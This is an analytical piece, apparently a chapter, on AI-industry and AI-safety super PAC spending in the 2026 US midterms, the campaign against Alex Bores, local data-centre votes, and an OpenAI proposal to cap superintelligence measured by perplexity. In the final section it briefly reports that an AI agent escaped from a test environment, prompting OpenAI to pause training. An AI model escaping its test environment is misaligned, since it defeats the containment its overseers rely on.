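In late August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate took the moratorium on state AI laws out of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium's supporters in the industry launched Leading the Future. This network of super PACs promised to spend $100 million supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing unfriendly ones. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Both companies had supported the moratorium, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*.

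Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the network. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign and runs a conservative consulting firm. They told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their network would be the "counterforce". They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. All but Ohio have since enacted safety laws for frontier AI developers.

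Most of the money came from three gifts. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These gifts total $75 million, and Citation Needed's spending tracker shows $75.1 million raised by the whole network. The other announced supporters, including the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, therefore seem to have given little by comparison.

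Leading the Future itself announced a much larger figure in April 2026, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is the non-profit behind the $10 million campaign for a national AI law and does not have to disclose its donors. The total may also include pledges, since the network had been expecting a second $25 million from the Brockmans.

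The network works through a separate arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The separation helps in primaries, where Democratic voters may distrust a committee that also pays for Republican advertisements. It also makes the original donors harder to trace. An Intercept investigation, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the network had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

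### The method it took from Fairshake

Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

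Spending money to defeat a politician works mainly by deterring others. Spending $10 million against each of 100 legislators would cost $1 billion, but if a fund visibly defeats two or three, the rest have to consider that they could be next. Each will weigh that risk against the votes they could win by regulating the industry, which were few in the case of crypto.

When Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of crypto, lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as quoted in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway, but Fairshake's claim could still influence other senators if they found it plausible.

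The advertisements do not have to mention the industry either. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it did not explicitly mention AI and included only a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination. Politicians and their staff know who paid for such an advertisement, even though most voters see only a message about Trump.

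As Leicht had argued, the method suits AI less well because many more voters care about it and a candidate can campaign on having been attacked. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He then made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June 2026, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. Utah is one of the most Republican states, so most of his voters supported the president he was defying.

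### The opposing groups

AI safety advocates had several rich donors to defend them, unlike crypto's critics, who had few. A few months after Leading the Future's launch, the advocates set up Public First, a rival network with the same structure. One arm, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats, and another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of Public First's two leaders.

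Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action. When it announced the first $20 million in February 2026, the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the money from being spent on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the movement can use the $40 million for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

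Guardrails Alliance has less money and a different purpose, which it told TechCrunch is "to make AI money politically toxic". Employees of AI companies and unions of teachers and professors fund it. Quartz reported that some of OpenAI's staff had promised it over $200,000 in July 2026, which put them in opposition to a super PAC that OpenAI's president had funded. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, uses similar tactics.

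Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, distinguishes these groups by whether they campaign on AI itself. Leading the Future and Public First together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked candidates for their positions on AI. If these attacks succeed, money from Leading the Future may lose a candidate votes, and the industry will have trouble rewarding its supporters as well as punishing its critics.

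### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety bill for frontier developers that was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. He was also running for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, which is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to take the seat.

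Some of the network's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software helps the immigration authorities. This was a serious charge in a Manhattan primary, and it was unrelated to the RAISE Act. Bores replied that he had quit because of the company's immigration work. The network probably did not object to Palantir on principle, since the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers.

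Bores's supporters responded by outspending his opponents. Days after the vote, Fortune (2026) reported that pro-safety super PACs had spent $19 million for him and Leading the Future $8 million against him, a total of $27 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, while Fortune's includes their allies, such as Dream NYC, a group funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

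The published figures for Public First's share also differ. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of Sledge's total, Public First spent about $13 million, but Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million. Reporters may have differed on which side to count some allied committee. By any of these figures, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by at least three to two.

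Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman and a former aide to the retiring congressman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, but without heavy spending from either camp. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

### Did the threat work?

The simplest reading is that Leading the Future's campaign worked. The industry targeted the sponsor of a state safety law, promised to keep him out of Congress, and he lost. Legislators considering similar bills may notice that $19 million in support did not prevent his defeat. Leading the Future also drew its opponents into spending much more than it did on a single House seat, which left them less for other races.

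Bores's allies drew the opposite conclusion from the result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not particularly fear. Calvin also pointed out to Axios that the network had said nothing to celebrate Bores's loss, which he took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. Bores told The Intercept that all the money had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

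They all have reasons to say so. Encode campaigns for regulation, and a losing candidate wants his campaign to have achieved something. Silence is also weak evidence, because a network accused of buying an election may prefer not to gloat even if it believes it succeeded.

The result is hard to interpret. A shift of a few points could have mattered, since several candidates ran and the winner got 39%, but nobody has shown that the attacks moved that many voters, or in which direction. Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, so the result was not a vote against it. Leading the Future spent $8 million, and if its aim was to elect a representative who would vote for light rules, it did not succeed.

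Other politicians' behaviour since the attack on Bores is better evidence of deterrence than the vote count in Manhattan. Hochul signed the RAISE Act, in a weaker form, a month after the network named Bores as a target. Illinois enacted its audit law the month after he lost, and Jay Obernolte introduced his FRONTIER Act in Congress at about the same time, with Democratic and Republican support. The attack did not stop people already committed to such bills. It may still have discouraged others from taking up AI regulation, as Leicht reported, but Public First's money could have contributed to that as well, since it showed how expensive any fight over AI might become.

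The campaign also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. The network had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all, half of it in 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he had no plans to give more, and that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that ten days earlier OpenAI had published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. In May, Brockman had also said that he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions, though he did not name the Bores race. His Slack message shows that the network's reputation was causing trouble inside OpenAI, whose president, Brockman, had provided a third of the network's funding.

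### The retreat from contested races

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly in competitive races. They were far more cautious in the autumn. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny, and eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

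Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, they stayed out of close races because their help might have hurt the candidates they favored. The network had $34 million in cash, so it was not short of money.

Leading the Future might have favoured primaries and safe seats even if voters had liked AI. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so each dollar buys more influence. A modest gift to a candidate certain to win in November can also earn goodwill from a member who may serve for decades. But the crypto industry's super PACs, whose method Leading the Future had copied, put $64 million into one contested Senate race in the same election.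 AI's unpopularity probably explains at least part of the difference between the two groups' spending.

### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By the next morning they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including those in Kansas and South Carolina, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

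Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race, supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including money spent on Graham's primary runoff, and Gage found $3.2 million in the federal records available on 6 November. All three figures cover only AI money, so they probably differ because of when and how people counted it.

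By Gage's account, the network's candidates also lost the other two competitive general-election races it entered. Aaron Flint lost in Montana after American Mission spent $590,428 on him, and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina. Buckhout's race is less clearly a loss for the network, because White records its $509,000 as primary spending, and she won her primary. An allied conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

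Leading the Future, which wanted lighter regulation than Public First, had one notable success outside the safest seats. In Florida's 25th District, it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who defeated the Republican Scott Singer, Public First's candidate. This was a rare general election race in which the two networks supported opposing candidates.

The Democrats Public First supported won, but most of its Republicans lost. The Democratic winners included Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the Colorado AI law that Trump singled out in his executive order, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener takes over the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The Republicans who lost included Rhett Marques in Alabama. Public First had spent $960,000 supporting him in the primary, and his district's new boundaries favoured Republicans.

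Guardrails Alliance also supported Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat after calling AI the most important issue of the election. He campaigned for a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, which are much stricter measures than the state laws accelerationists spent 2025 trying to override.

The published totals for all this spending range from $50 million to $250 million because they cover different groups:

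| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, federal filings to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry. The remaining $80 million is consistent with the $79 million in Stan's article, which comes from White's tracker. Gage uses a tracker run by the publication Transformer, whose total was slightly lower. By Gage's count, the accelerationists' opponents outspent them by about eight to five.

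White reported on 4 November that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races then decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto's unsuccessful attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate. Without that race, the losing side received less than the winning side. Because White's figures combine crypto and AI money, they can't be used to measure how well Leading the Future did. The Ohio race also explains why White reported that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, while Sledge, who left out crypto, found only 5%.

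### Why win rates prove little

After the June primaries, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only Bores's. Two groups with opposite aims can both win nearly every time only if they seldom back opposing candidates and mostly choose candidates who would have done well without them.

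Fairshake's record shows how much the choice of races matters. Its spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If its money had no effect and the competitive races were coin tosses, it would still have expected to win 83 of the 92 races (74 + 9), or 90%.

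Counting only competitive races removes this problem but not the effect of a national swing. White, in *Election results*, classes a race as competitive when forecasters rate it a toss-up or as leaning toward one party. In a year like 2026, most such races go to the same party. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, and Republicans also lost Senate seats in Texas and Maine. Graham might well have lost even if no AI company had been involved in her race.

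The movement's opponents have the same difficulty with their victories. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with a perfect record because all eleven of their targets lost. Both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him, and a swing against Republicans cannot explain that. Still, members of Congress lose for many reasons, and one defeat is very little evidence of the group's influence.

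A better test would compare the candidates a group supported with others from the same party in similar districts where it spent nothing. If Leading the Future's Republicans did two points better than comparable Republicans, its money may have helped even though they lost. This comparison could still mislead, because groups choose candidates partly on private polling.

Leading the Future responded to the results by telling Politico that it was planning for more than one election and that "2028 will show who actually cares". This is a reasonable position for a group that supports safe incumbents, since it doesn't need to change who wins. It needs members who will listen to it and vote for a federal law that overrides state ones. By that standard, nobody can judge the spending until the new Congress votes on preemption. But the spending is also meant to deter the rest of Congress, and they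 have less to fear from a network that loses every visible fight in November.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Almost 20 of them were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies that seek tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

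Towns are more likely to vote on data centres when a company wants to build one nearby and residents have already organised against it, so these votes don't represent the country as a whole. Even so, losing 40 out of 41 is remarkable, and the losses directly harm the accelerationists' cause. Accelerationists can oppose a state safety law in court or ask Congress to override it, but companies cannot train models in data centres they aren't allowed to build.

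In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll does not show which way the issue moved them, but the ballot measures and the candidates' behaviour suggest that it moved them against the industry. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to the analysis Merchant quotes. The industry's own super PACs mostly advertised on other subjects.

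*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping to shape key races, but it would be going too far to say that AI decided the election. Friedman saw the result mainly as a repudiation of Trump, which is a more natural explanation for a swing that reached districts where no data centre was expected. For the dispute over tactics, the size of AI's effect may matter less than the change since 2024. Politicians lost nothing by giving in to Fairshake that year, but by November 2026 many thought they could gain votes by defying the AI industry.

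### The Altman–Brockman proposal

Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On 30 November he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They wrote that competition drives progress and that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

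Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal's two principles: the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wanted all the leading companies to accept the same rules, because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. They said OpenAI had already accepted "a real competitive cost" in September, when it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment.

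To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the week before. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as intelligence. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has.

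Perplexity would nevertheless be an awkward basis for a limit. Scores would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text and divided it up in the same way. Further training can also make a model much better at programming or hacking while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text. And language models already predict text better than people do, so the score does not measure how far a model is ahead of humans at anything else, which is the lead Altman and Brockman want to limit.

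Altman and Brockman also leave out details that a law would need: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that did not. Competitors who agree to hold back their products might also need the government's approval to avoid antitrust problems. Altman had asked the United Nations Security Council in September for shared international standards, but neither that speech nor the new post included a bill for Congress to pass.

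Brockman's signature on the document is still striking, because he had given $25 million to a network that promised to oppose "policies that stifle innovation". A ceiling on how capable AI may become would restrict innovation more than any of the state laws that network had fought. The two positions can be reconciled, since someone may want the leading companies to agree on a few extreme dangers and still object to fifty states writing rules. But the document is very far from the e/acc founders' view that nobody can stop progress or should try to.

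Hours before the OpenAI post, Dario Amodei published a 4,000-word essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Five months after the rival super PACs fought over Bores, a major donor to each side was publicly asking for limits on the most powerful AI.

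Leading the Future has given no sign that it will follow Brockman. It finished the election with just over $20 million and says it will continue through 2028, when both parties choose new presidential candidates. Without the Brockmans' second gift, it will depend even more on Andreessen and Horowitz, who have supplied about two-thirds of its money so far.
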